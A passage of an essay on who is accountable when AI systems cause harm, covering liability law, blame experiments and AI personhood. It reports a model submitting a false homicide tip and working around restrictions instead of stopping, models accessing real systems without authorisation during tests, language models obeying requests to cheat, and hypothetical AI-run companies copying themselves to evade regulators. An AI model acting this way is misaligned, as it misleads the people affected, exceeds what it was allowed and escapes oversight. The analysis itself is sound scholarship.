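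Closing one gap can leave the others open. If an insurance fund paid the café worker within a week, she could pay her rent, but nobody would have explained the refusal or fixed the summary. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, for "meaningful human control", which means it should respond to the relevant human reasons and suit what people can actually do. In the benefits office, the clerk would at least need enough time to read the file.

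### Paying without being at fault

Under strict liability, a person or company pays for certain kinds of harm even if they were careful. The usual justification is that they chose to run the risk, benefit from it, and can insure against it.

Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain propose adapting the way medieval English law dealt with dogs to AI systems. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, introduces their proposal with the example of New York City's business-advice chatbot, which told owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, although nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give these answers.

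The Harvard researchers classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can be held responsible for them. They compare the chatbot to a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal whose owner should put right any harm it does. Software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is more like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Freely copied models that thousands of developers have modified are like foxes, which people mostly tolerate, and dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves. The AI agent in the benefits office is probably closer to the pit bull, because somebody could lose their home if it makes a mistake.

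The comparison with dogs is useful because a dog pursues its own goals, yet its owner pays for the harm it causes. So people can accept that an AI system is an agent without accepting that this excuses anyone. But strict liability determines only who pays. A careful owner whose dog bites a postman for the first time may owe him money without deserving blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, blaming the operator protects the machine, or at least its reputation.

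Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble, but had kept the reactor running.

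A more recent example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and the car's built-in emergency braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging Uber (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

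The driver bore some of the blame, since federal investigators concluded that she had been distracted. Elish objects to how much the driver was blamed. Research on automation has repeatedly found that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention and then taking over in an emergency. A company that gives someone this job can expect them to fail at it sometimes.

Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than its operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and months of investigation had identified the manufacturer's fault before the public heard about it. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they seem to have had a chance to stop it. However, a few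 chosen cases can't show how often this happens, and experiments on blame are better suited to finding out.

### Who did what in the benefits office

The company that developed the AI agent couldn't have predicted what the agent would do with this particular letter. But the city's rules allow such letters, so the company could have predicted that some claimants would send them. If it had tested the agent on some, found that it missed one in twenty, and told the office, it would have provided something like Matthias's instructions for use, but with an error rate instead of a guarantee. Much of the responsibility for what followed would then have passed to the office. If the company tested the agent only on payslips, its failure to foresee the problem hardly excuses it.

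The office can least plausibly claim a responsibility gap. It chose the system, decided how many files one clerk should review, and could stop using the system at any time. It couldn't know in advance which refusals would be wrong, but it could have had someone reread fifty of them every month. There is more reason for checks like this when a system is less predictable.

The manager wanted quick decisions and did not intend wrongful refusals. But he measured only how quickly files closed, and a refusal closes a file as a payment does. He could have foreseen that this target would push a person or a machine toward refusing incomplete claims. The city may have pressed him to clear a backlog, in which case it shares some of the responsibility.

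The last person to consider is the clerk. If his afternoon lasts four hours, he has four minutes for each of his sixty files. If reading a file properly takes fifteen minutes, reading them all would take fifteen hours. He could have opened this file but not all of them, and nothing in the summary marked this one out. He could also have told the manager that his review had become a formality, and if he kept quiet, he is partly to blame. But if the office disciplined him and changed nothing else, he would be its moral crumple zone, and the next clerk would soon sign a similar refusal.

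So there is probably no responsibility gap in this case. Several people each did less than they should have, and the failings of one don't excuse the others or reduce their blame. There would be a gap in culpability if the developer had tested such letters, the office had checked its refusals, and the clerk had read the whole file, but the error had still got through. Nobody would then deserve blame, but the office would still owe the claimant her money and an explanation.

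### What courts and lawmakers have decided

A small Canadian case shows that a court may need to know little about the software to decide who is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares and was wrongly told that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

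The tribunal asked whether the company had been careful enough with something it offered to the public, without tracing the mistake to any employee or programmer. The same question could apply to the benefits office. However, the tribunal is a low-level one, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that supplied the hiring software. Derek Mobley had applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's platform, and none of them hired him. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and here the term refers to the company, not its software.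 In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged forty or over could join. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated, but they suggest that suppliers, as well as their customers, may have to answer for it.

In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, who are liable for harm from a defect even if nobody proves negligence. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning after its sale, so Matthias's lifts could still be found defective even if they learned their faulty behaviour after installation. If a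 case is so technical that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one.

The directive would not help the café worker, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of some data, but not purely financial losses such as an unpaid benefit. Her best route is probably to appeal the office's decision. *Operational Agency* describes a 2017 US case in which a court objected that Houston teachers had no meaningful way to check the secret algorithm that scored their work. That objection concerns public accountability and doesn't require showing who caused an error.

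If a hacker broke into the benefits system and made it refuse claims, the developer and the office would ordinarily be liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, had contributed to the risk. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh thinks this can leave victims without a remedy, and suggests strict liability or compulsory insurance.

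### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, although it had none.

The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found the tip in the website's records. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic published its own report on 9 October, which also described other cases, including one in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should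 have stopped first. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic answered for what its model did, and nobody seems to have suggested that the model should answer for it. The company notified every agency involved, briefed the White House on the cases involving US government bodies, and said it was changing how it trains its models. The police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and said the companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information.

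There was no obvious responsibility gap here. Anthropic built the model, set the task and ran it on the live internet. It may not have foreseen a false murder tip, but a system that invents and carries out tasks on random webpages will predictably fill in some real forms. Accountability in Bovens's sense was less secure, because it requires a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences. The police could criticise Anthropic only because Anthropic had told them, more than eleven weeks after the event, and a company that kept quiet might never have had to explain anything.

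An earlier disclosure looks more like the problem of many hands. On 30 July, Anthropic said some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. If each thought the other had closed the connection, this was a gap in active responsibility that could arise between any two contractors.

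### Using a system's agency to trace human fault

Some legal scholars want the law to take account of how AI systems pursue goals, but not to make the systems themselves liable. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang describe behaviour that is partly random, changes as people interact with it, and adapts to new contexts. They argue that such behaviour can make human and machine contributions impossible to separate, and that courts should then place responsibility on whoever was best able to manage the risk beforehand instead of trying to separate them.

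For high-risk uses, Mukherjee and Chang suggest strict liability for developers and wider liability for the organisations that use the systems, reduced for those that can show they tested and monitored the systems carefully. For common, smaller harms, they suggest a compensation fund like the US fund for vaccine injuries. The café worker could then get her money without proving where the error began.

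They also warn of an "enterprise responsibility gap". Vicarious liability covers employees, and a program isn't one, so a company might profit from a program's work and avoid paying for the harm it causes. Their example is a hiring system that becomes biased without anyone intending it. It isn't the best example because, as they note, US anti-discrimination law can hold employers liable for the effects of such tools even if a vendor built them. In *Moffatt*, too, a tribunal found the company itself careless, without treating the chatbot as an employee.

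The claim that contributions can't be separated also seems too strong for many cases. The benefits system's log would probably show that the employer's letter arrived, that the system filed it under the wrong heading, and that the summary left it out. Even if nobody could explain why the system misfiled it, a tribunal could work out who might have caught the error.

*Operational Agency*, by the same two authors, takes this more traditional approach and proposes using features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. The goals the system pursues are evidence of their intent, what it can predict is evidence of their foresight, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. A court can then use a diagram of causes to help divide responsibility among those who developed, adapted, deployed and used the system. In the benefits office, a court might find that the system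 prioritised closing files over paying people correctly, that it could recognise an employer's letter when asked, and that nothing stopped it from recommending refusal while a document was unread.

The missing safeguard would be good evidence of carelessness. The system's goals are less reliable evidence of what anyone intended. The language model collected useless keys in a maze without being asked to, so a court that inferred its developers' wishes from its behaviour would have been wrong. A system's goals can still be good evidence of what its owners should have noticed through testing.

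The legal scholars Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also reject both legal personality for AI systems and the view that they are "mere tools". Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) lists the four concepts in their framework: artifactuality, affordance, agentivity and attribution. In their ordinary senses, these words refer to the system being made by people, what it enables them to do, how far it behaves like an agent, and to whom the law should attribute its behaviour. Allen and Gamper hold that a human being or an existing legal person, such as a company, must always ultimately bear liability. They argue that the law should require proof of fault, impose strict liability or prohibit the use depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable the system is.

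Under this approach, the benefits office would probably face stricter rules if the city removed the clerk, or if nobody could find out why the system recommended a refusal. The office would also have a reason to make sure that the clerk actually supervises the system, which isn't possible with four minutes per file.

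## Whom do people blame when an AI system decides?

People may blame the human, the AI system or both, depending mainly on who made the mistake and how much freedom the system seemed to have. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone suggests that people tend to blame the nearest human operator too much. Experiments have found this bias in some situations and the opposite in others. They also show that people can behave less honestly when they leave the details to a machine.

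These studies measure what people think and do, so they can't show who is actually responsible. But opinions about blame still matter, because jurors and managers act on them. If agency is a status that people confer by holding one another to account, as Timaite and Castelle argue, these studies are also some evidence of whether people confer it on AI systems.

### When a human and a machine share the work

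Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gave people stories about cars with two drivers, one who drove and one who watched and could take over. Either could be a human or a machine, and the car always killed a pedestrian. In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver, and did so about equally whether that driver was a human or a machine.

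In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, the first by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to step in. Participants then blamed the machine less if it shared the car with a human. A machine that drove got an average blame rating of 57 when a human watched and 68 when another machine watched, although it did the same thing in both cases. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they weren't excusing the machine for being a worse driver. However, the machine's ratings combine blame on the car with blame on its manufacturer, so participants may have been lenient partly towards the company. The difference also disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

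More recent work on lending decisions found a similar pattern. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people, in which a team made a harmful mistake and it was unclear which member was responsible. Participants assigned the human about 10 points more responsibility when their teammate was an AI system than when it was another human. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human in the team. The researchers think people see the AI system as less autonomous and so assume the human was in charge.

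But people don't always blame themselves. According to *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who answered questions with ChatGPT's help tended to claim credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors. The results may differ because the students were explaining their own real mistakes, whereas the lending mistakes were imaginary.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. In two surveys of about 200 people each, participants read about real defendants in Florida who were seeking bail. In one survey, a human or an AI program advised the judge, and in the other, a human or an AI program made the decision. Participants blamed the humans and the programs to a similar degree, but they gave humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task. Blame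 was among the lowest-rated kinds of responsibility for both. Participants agreed most that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision. So people seem to want an explanation from an AI system even when they don't much want to blame it.

### How free or human-like the system seems

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado told about 160 people that an AI system had hacked into bank accounts after talking to a user. They varied who had chosen the goal of getting money and who had chosen hacking as the means. Participants then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

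| Who chose what | Blame on the AI system | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the means | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI system chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| The AI system chose both | 73 | 49 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI system once it chose the means. Choosing the goal as well made no further difference. Some philosophers deny that AI systems are agents in their own right because people supply their goals, but participants didn't seem to give much weight to who supplied the goal.

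Participants held humans to a higher standard than AI systems. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI system asked for money and a human decided to hack the bank, the human's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI system when it made the same decision.

The number of parties in the story also affected blame. In another version, the AI system again chose to hack the bank, but a developer had skipped the safety tests. Participants gave the developer a blame score of 82. The user's score fell, while the AI system's hardly changed. A further version described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's score fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could raise one score without lowering another.

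People who shift blame towards an AI system when it has more freedom aren't necessarily biased. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a seven-point scale, the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 at low involvement to 3.9 at high involvement, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But the human also had less authority in the scenarios with more AI involvement, and it is reasonable to hold people less responsible when they have less control.

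A better test of bias makes the system seem more like a person without changing what anyone controls. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told 101 people about an AI system that had shown a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. Some read that the system was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar, while the others read a plain description. On average, the first group assigned 10% of the responsibility to the system and 23% to the company, compared with 6% and 29% in the second group.

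Both differences were barely statistically significant on a test that looked for a change in only one direction. In an earlier experiment with 163 people, Joo had participants rate each party separately instead of dividing 100% of the blame among them. A human-like description again raised the blame on the AI system, from 2.4 to 3.0 out of 7, but the blame on the company didn't fall. So the company's share of the blame may have fallen in the later experiment only because the shares had to total 100%.

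Grammar alone seems to affect blame even less. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) had 122 students read about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. In one version, Dr. A.I. "recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the company had designed the chatbot as a tool, and it generated the recommendation. Students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 out of 100 in the first version and 49 in the second. In a statistical model, the first wording slightly raised the ratings of students with little experience of AI. If these results are typical, writing that a system "decides" shifts less blame than telling a story in which it is free to choose.

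### When the AI system can't be at fault

The law doesn't let a program bear fault, so anyone who blames an AI system in court has to shift that blame elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where it goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the system, and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone.

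The researchers then explained that the AI system couldn't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide it again. Three of them had started with the same figures for a case about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
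| Third juror's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the system's whole share to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third gave the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share. Many US states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so on a loss of $100,000, the third juror's revision would cost the victim $15,000.

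In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Many of these jurors, like the second juror, had only scaled up their earlier figures. In 26 judgements, however, the victim or the user received more blame than scaling up would explain. Some of this extra blame may reflect ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list.

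Nguyen and colleagues also asked the jurors to what extent the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. The jurors' answers were at most weakly related to how much they had blamed the AI system. Apparently, people can blame a machine without thinking it has a mind.

### Leaving the lie to the machine

Delegation can also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

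The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a program do it for them. They instructed the program in one of three ways, each vaguer than the last:

| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | State what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
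| A program trained on examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at almost the same rates as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could avoid spelling out the lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to acknowledge that they are asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the program. The results fit this explanation, but two findings complicate it. Honesty also fell among people who wrote rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, so delegating may make people less honest even when their instructions are explicit.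 Participants' answers about their moral feelings also showed no clear pattern.

The 15% figure includes only participants who chose the most accurate of the dial's seven settings, the only one counted as honest. Anyone who moved the dial by a single notch counted as a partial cheat, so we can't conclude that the other 85% all told the program to lie as much as possible. The main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead, so the way they counted doesn't explain the effect.

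Vagueness seems to matter more than whether the helper is a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human and some for an AI system. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between humans and machines. A fourth study used a more realistic task, in which people reported their earnings and paid the Red Cross 35% of what they declared. Here they did ask machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 83% of the income on average, against 85% for human helpers.

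When told to be completely dishonest, human helpers complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax task. Reminding the models that dishonesty is unfair often had little effect. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's request worked best. Developers have long since replaced the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), so current rates may be quite different. The findings about the people giving the instructions are less likely to be out of date.

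None of this moves responsibility from the person to the program. A participant who set the dial to profit knew what the program would probably do and chose that setting for the money. The experiments show that people find it easier to do wrong through a program, which is a reason to watch them more closely.

The manager of the benefits office also gave a goal and left the means open, so he never had to write a rule that refused claimants like the café worker. The comparison is loose because he wasn't trying to cheat anyone. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where players must contribute to prevent a shared loss.

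### Calling the system an employee

In the experiment closest to the clerk's situation, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, asked 1,261 finance and human resources managers to check documents that contained deliberate errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to how many errors the managers caught or whom they held accountable.

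Describing the AI as an employee did make a difference among the 23% of managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In this group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught about 16% fewer errors and asked for a further review about 44% more often than those who thought they were using an AI tool. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. One manager said in an interview that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

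This work is preliminary, and its striking results come from fewer than 300 people divided among three labels. The organisations that put AI agents on their charts also tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance, so something other than the chart may explain why their managers responded to the label. But if the effect is real, a benefits office that introduced its AI agent to the clerk as a new colleague could expect him to miss more errors and feel less accountable for them, even though his duties stayed the same. Wiles and colleagues suggest that organisations name a person who is ultimately responsible for each AI agent's work, and set standards for reviewing that work so that reviewers don't ask for a second opinion instead of reading the file.

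## Can the law treat an AI system as a person?

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, as legislatures have done with companies and some rivers. No AI system has that status so far, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Whether one should have it depends largely on what the status would achieve, and especially on who would pay for any harm the system caused.

### A bundle of rights and duties

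Legal personhood is a device for making rights and duties workable. If a company with 4,000 shareholders buys desks, the seller needs one contract with the company instead of 4,000 with its owners, and a court can enforce that contract without asking whether the company has a mind. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note in *The Rights Monster* that scholars traditionally credit the idea to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 explained how monasteries could hold rights. He stressed that a monastery has no soul, so its rights differ in kind from a human being's.

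Scholars still disagree about what corporate personhood describes. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) contrasts an aggregate theory, on which "the company" is shorthand for arrangements among its members, with a realist theory, on which companies have some independent reality. List and Pettit's arguments about group agents support the realist theory for well-organised companies. But a newly registered company with no staff, plans or money is already a legal person, and hardly anyone would say it believes or wants anything.

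Lawmakers can also give a legal person some rights and duties without the rest. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) applies this "bundle theory" of personhood to AI, without taking a side on whether AI systems should be persons. The abilities to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued matter most in business. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, calls these "thin" personhood, in contrast to the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes the vote and free speech. The line is less clear in practice because, as Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, companies in the United States can already spend money to influence elections.

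A legislature can also withhold a single legal right. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Delaware law in effect since April 2026 bars any non-human entity, including an AI agent, from being licensed as a nurse or physician.

Some combinations of legal rights and duties are useless. Suppose the city made the AI agent in the benefits office a legal person that could be sued but couldn't own anything. The café worker could win her case but would collect nothing. *From Slaves to Synths?* gives the example of a self-driving car with its own legal personality, whose manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages. If the city instead gave the AI agent an account with $20,000 in it, the café worker could collect what she was owed. But the money would come from the city, whose decision she can already appeal.

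### Where an individual AI system fits

Fourie's typology helps to separate the legal question from the moral one. It classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, whether it belongs to an individual or a collective, and whether its bearer is human or non-human. Fourie then rates how well established each of the eight combinations is:

| Combination | Example | Fourie's rating |
|---|---|---|
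| Moral, individual, human | An adult who keeps a promise | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a lease | Conventional |
| Legal, collective, non-human | A company that owns a factory | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation that answers for past wrongs | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | Co-authors who are jointly liable for libel | Contested |
| Moral, collective, non-human | A company that deserves blame | Contested |
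| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal or AI system with legal capacities | Controversial |
| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system that deserves blame | Controversial |

An individual AI system could belong only in the last two rows. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the high threshold for moral agency, but is more open to legal agency. Existing law can often attribute what a system does to its developer or to the company that uses it. Fourie is considering the remaining cases, where a capable system's behavior is persistent, hard to detect and impossible to trace to a particular human decision. In those cases, legal agency would add accountability without replacing the responsibility of developers, owners and users.

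It is unclear what a penalty would mean for such an agent. Fourie points out that employees remain legal agents in their own right while they work for a company, which suggests that a penalty need not fall on the company behind the system. But an employee has savings and a life outside work that a court can affect. Fourie also acknowledges that the reason for recognising these systems as agents is that people can't reliably detect or steer what they do. That makes it harder to hold them to account.

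The typology also has trouble classifying a company run by a single AI system. It is legally a company, which puts it in the conventional third row, but its decisions come from an individual AI system, which belongs in the controversial seventh. A legislature could therefore give an AI system most of the practical powers of a legal person without declaring it one.

### An AI system that outlives its owner

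Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give to which AI systems, and think it is a mistake to ask what a person really is. The law might, for example, make a system subject to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

Their main example is an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, and it carries on for years before it harms somebody. If volunteers around the world contributed to its code, a court may be unable to identify any person who should answer for the harm. (The owner's heirs might ordinarily inherit the system, so the hard case is one in which nobody can find out who the owner was.)

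Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If no one comes forward to defend it and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI system's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

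They also discuss New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognises it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have duties to care for it. Unlike the ship's bundle, which is mostly duties, the river's consists mostly of what others owe it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has talked for decades to an AI system trained on a grandmother's diaries and messages. Her great-grandchildren might come to regard it as an ancestor too. But a company might design such a system to make the family dependent on it, and Leibo and colleagues warn that AI companions can exploit people's tendency to treat them as persons.

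The comparison with ships is the more persuasive one, but it depends on ships being valuable, having to come into harbour, and being hard to copy quickly. A court that seizes one copy of a program may leave others running. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI systems to be "addressable", which means that people can identify them, contact them and impose consequences on them, perhaps through an official register or a cryptographic identity. This would work well for owners who cooperate, but somebody who wants to release an untraceable system has good reason not to register it.

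*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes another way to deal with copying. A legal person called an "A-corp", which has human owners, would be responsible for the acts of AI systems that split, copy themselves and vanish. If a purchasing system made forty copies of itself one afternoon to negotiate with forty suppliers and deleted them by evening, a supplier with a complaint could still sue the A-corp. But because an A-corp has human owners, it doesn't solve the problem of the system that outlives everyone connected with it.

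### Companies with nobody to imprison

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose personhood for AI systems of any kind. They distinguish "natural" persons, who have rights because of what they are, from "juristic" persons such as companies, which are given rights for practical reasons. Leibo and colleagues regard this distinction as largely a relic. Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel both joy and suffering. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness the systems did have would be of the wrong kind, partly because the systems increasingly work as swarms.

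That argument doesn't apply to juristic personhood, since companies aren't conscious either. Hoel and Aguirre's concern here is control. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, summarises their account of "machine corporations", companies run by software with no person a court can imprison. The worst penalty for such a company is a fine or dissolution.

Suppose that breaking a safety rule would earn a company $3 million, and that it has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $10 million. The expected fine is $2 million, so the company would expect to profit from breaking the rule. A human manager facing the same figures also has to consider the chance of going to prison. Courts often fine a company without imprisoning anyone, so the difference may be smaller than this example suggests. It would be greatest for the most serious crimes.

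Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of machine corporations that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and creates new companies. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove what a company intended, because the evidence could be spread across millions or billions of documents recording the software's reasoning, some in a form that people can't read.

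*How to Count AIs* and Hoel and Aguirre both start from the fact that software can copy itself, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Much depends on whether a real person stands behind the company. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. They admit that they don't know how to stop people from taking money to play this part. Someone paid to do so would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions they didn't control.

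Their other worry is a slippery slope. Hoel writes that an AI system in charge of a company would effectively inherit the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections, and could use them to press for more. If AI systems gained the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. One reply is that legislatures can grant a few powers and stop there, as Delaware did when it reserved medical licences for humans. The example of rivers, which have been legal persons for years without anyone proposing to let them vote, is weaker support for this reply, because AI systems, unlike rivers, could hire lobbyists and write persuasive articles about their rights.

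Some critics think the companies that build AI systems would benefit most from robot rights. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compares robot rights to corporate rights and calls them a smoke screen that threatens to protect the industry from accountability. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe how Character.AI responded to a lawsuit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had talked to its chatbot for months. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that product-liability law didn't apply because it offered a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument. As this case shows, disputes over rights can arise without anyone claiming that the chatbot is a person.

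In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, to make people safer. A system that can gain from trading with people could lose those gains by turning against them. This incentive would matter only for systems with lasting goals of their own, and experiments so far have mostly tested goals that people set in a prompt.

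### One owner and a hundred companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a question about money, according to the abstract of his paper reprinted in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026). If a company can't pay its debts, the law normally lets its owners keep whatever they own outside it. This encourages people to start businesses, but it leaves some victims unpaid. Zucca first argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so one owner can divide a business among a great many of them.

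Suppose an owner has $10 million in a business that uses 100 AI agents, each with its own customers. If everything is in one company and one agent causes $5 million of harm, the company can pay the victims in full. If the owner instead forms a separate company for each agent and puts $100,000 into each, the victims can claim only against the company that harmed them. They recover $100,000 of their $5 million, or 2%, and the owner still has $9.9 million in the other companies.

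Requiring each company to hold a minimum amount gives victims only limited protection. If the minimum were $500,000, the owner could still form 20 companies, and the victims would recover 10% of their losses.

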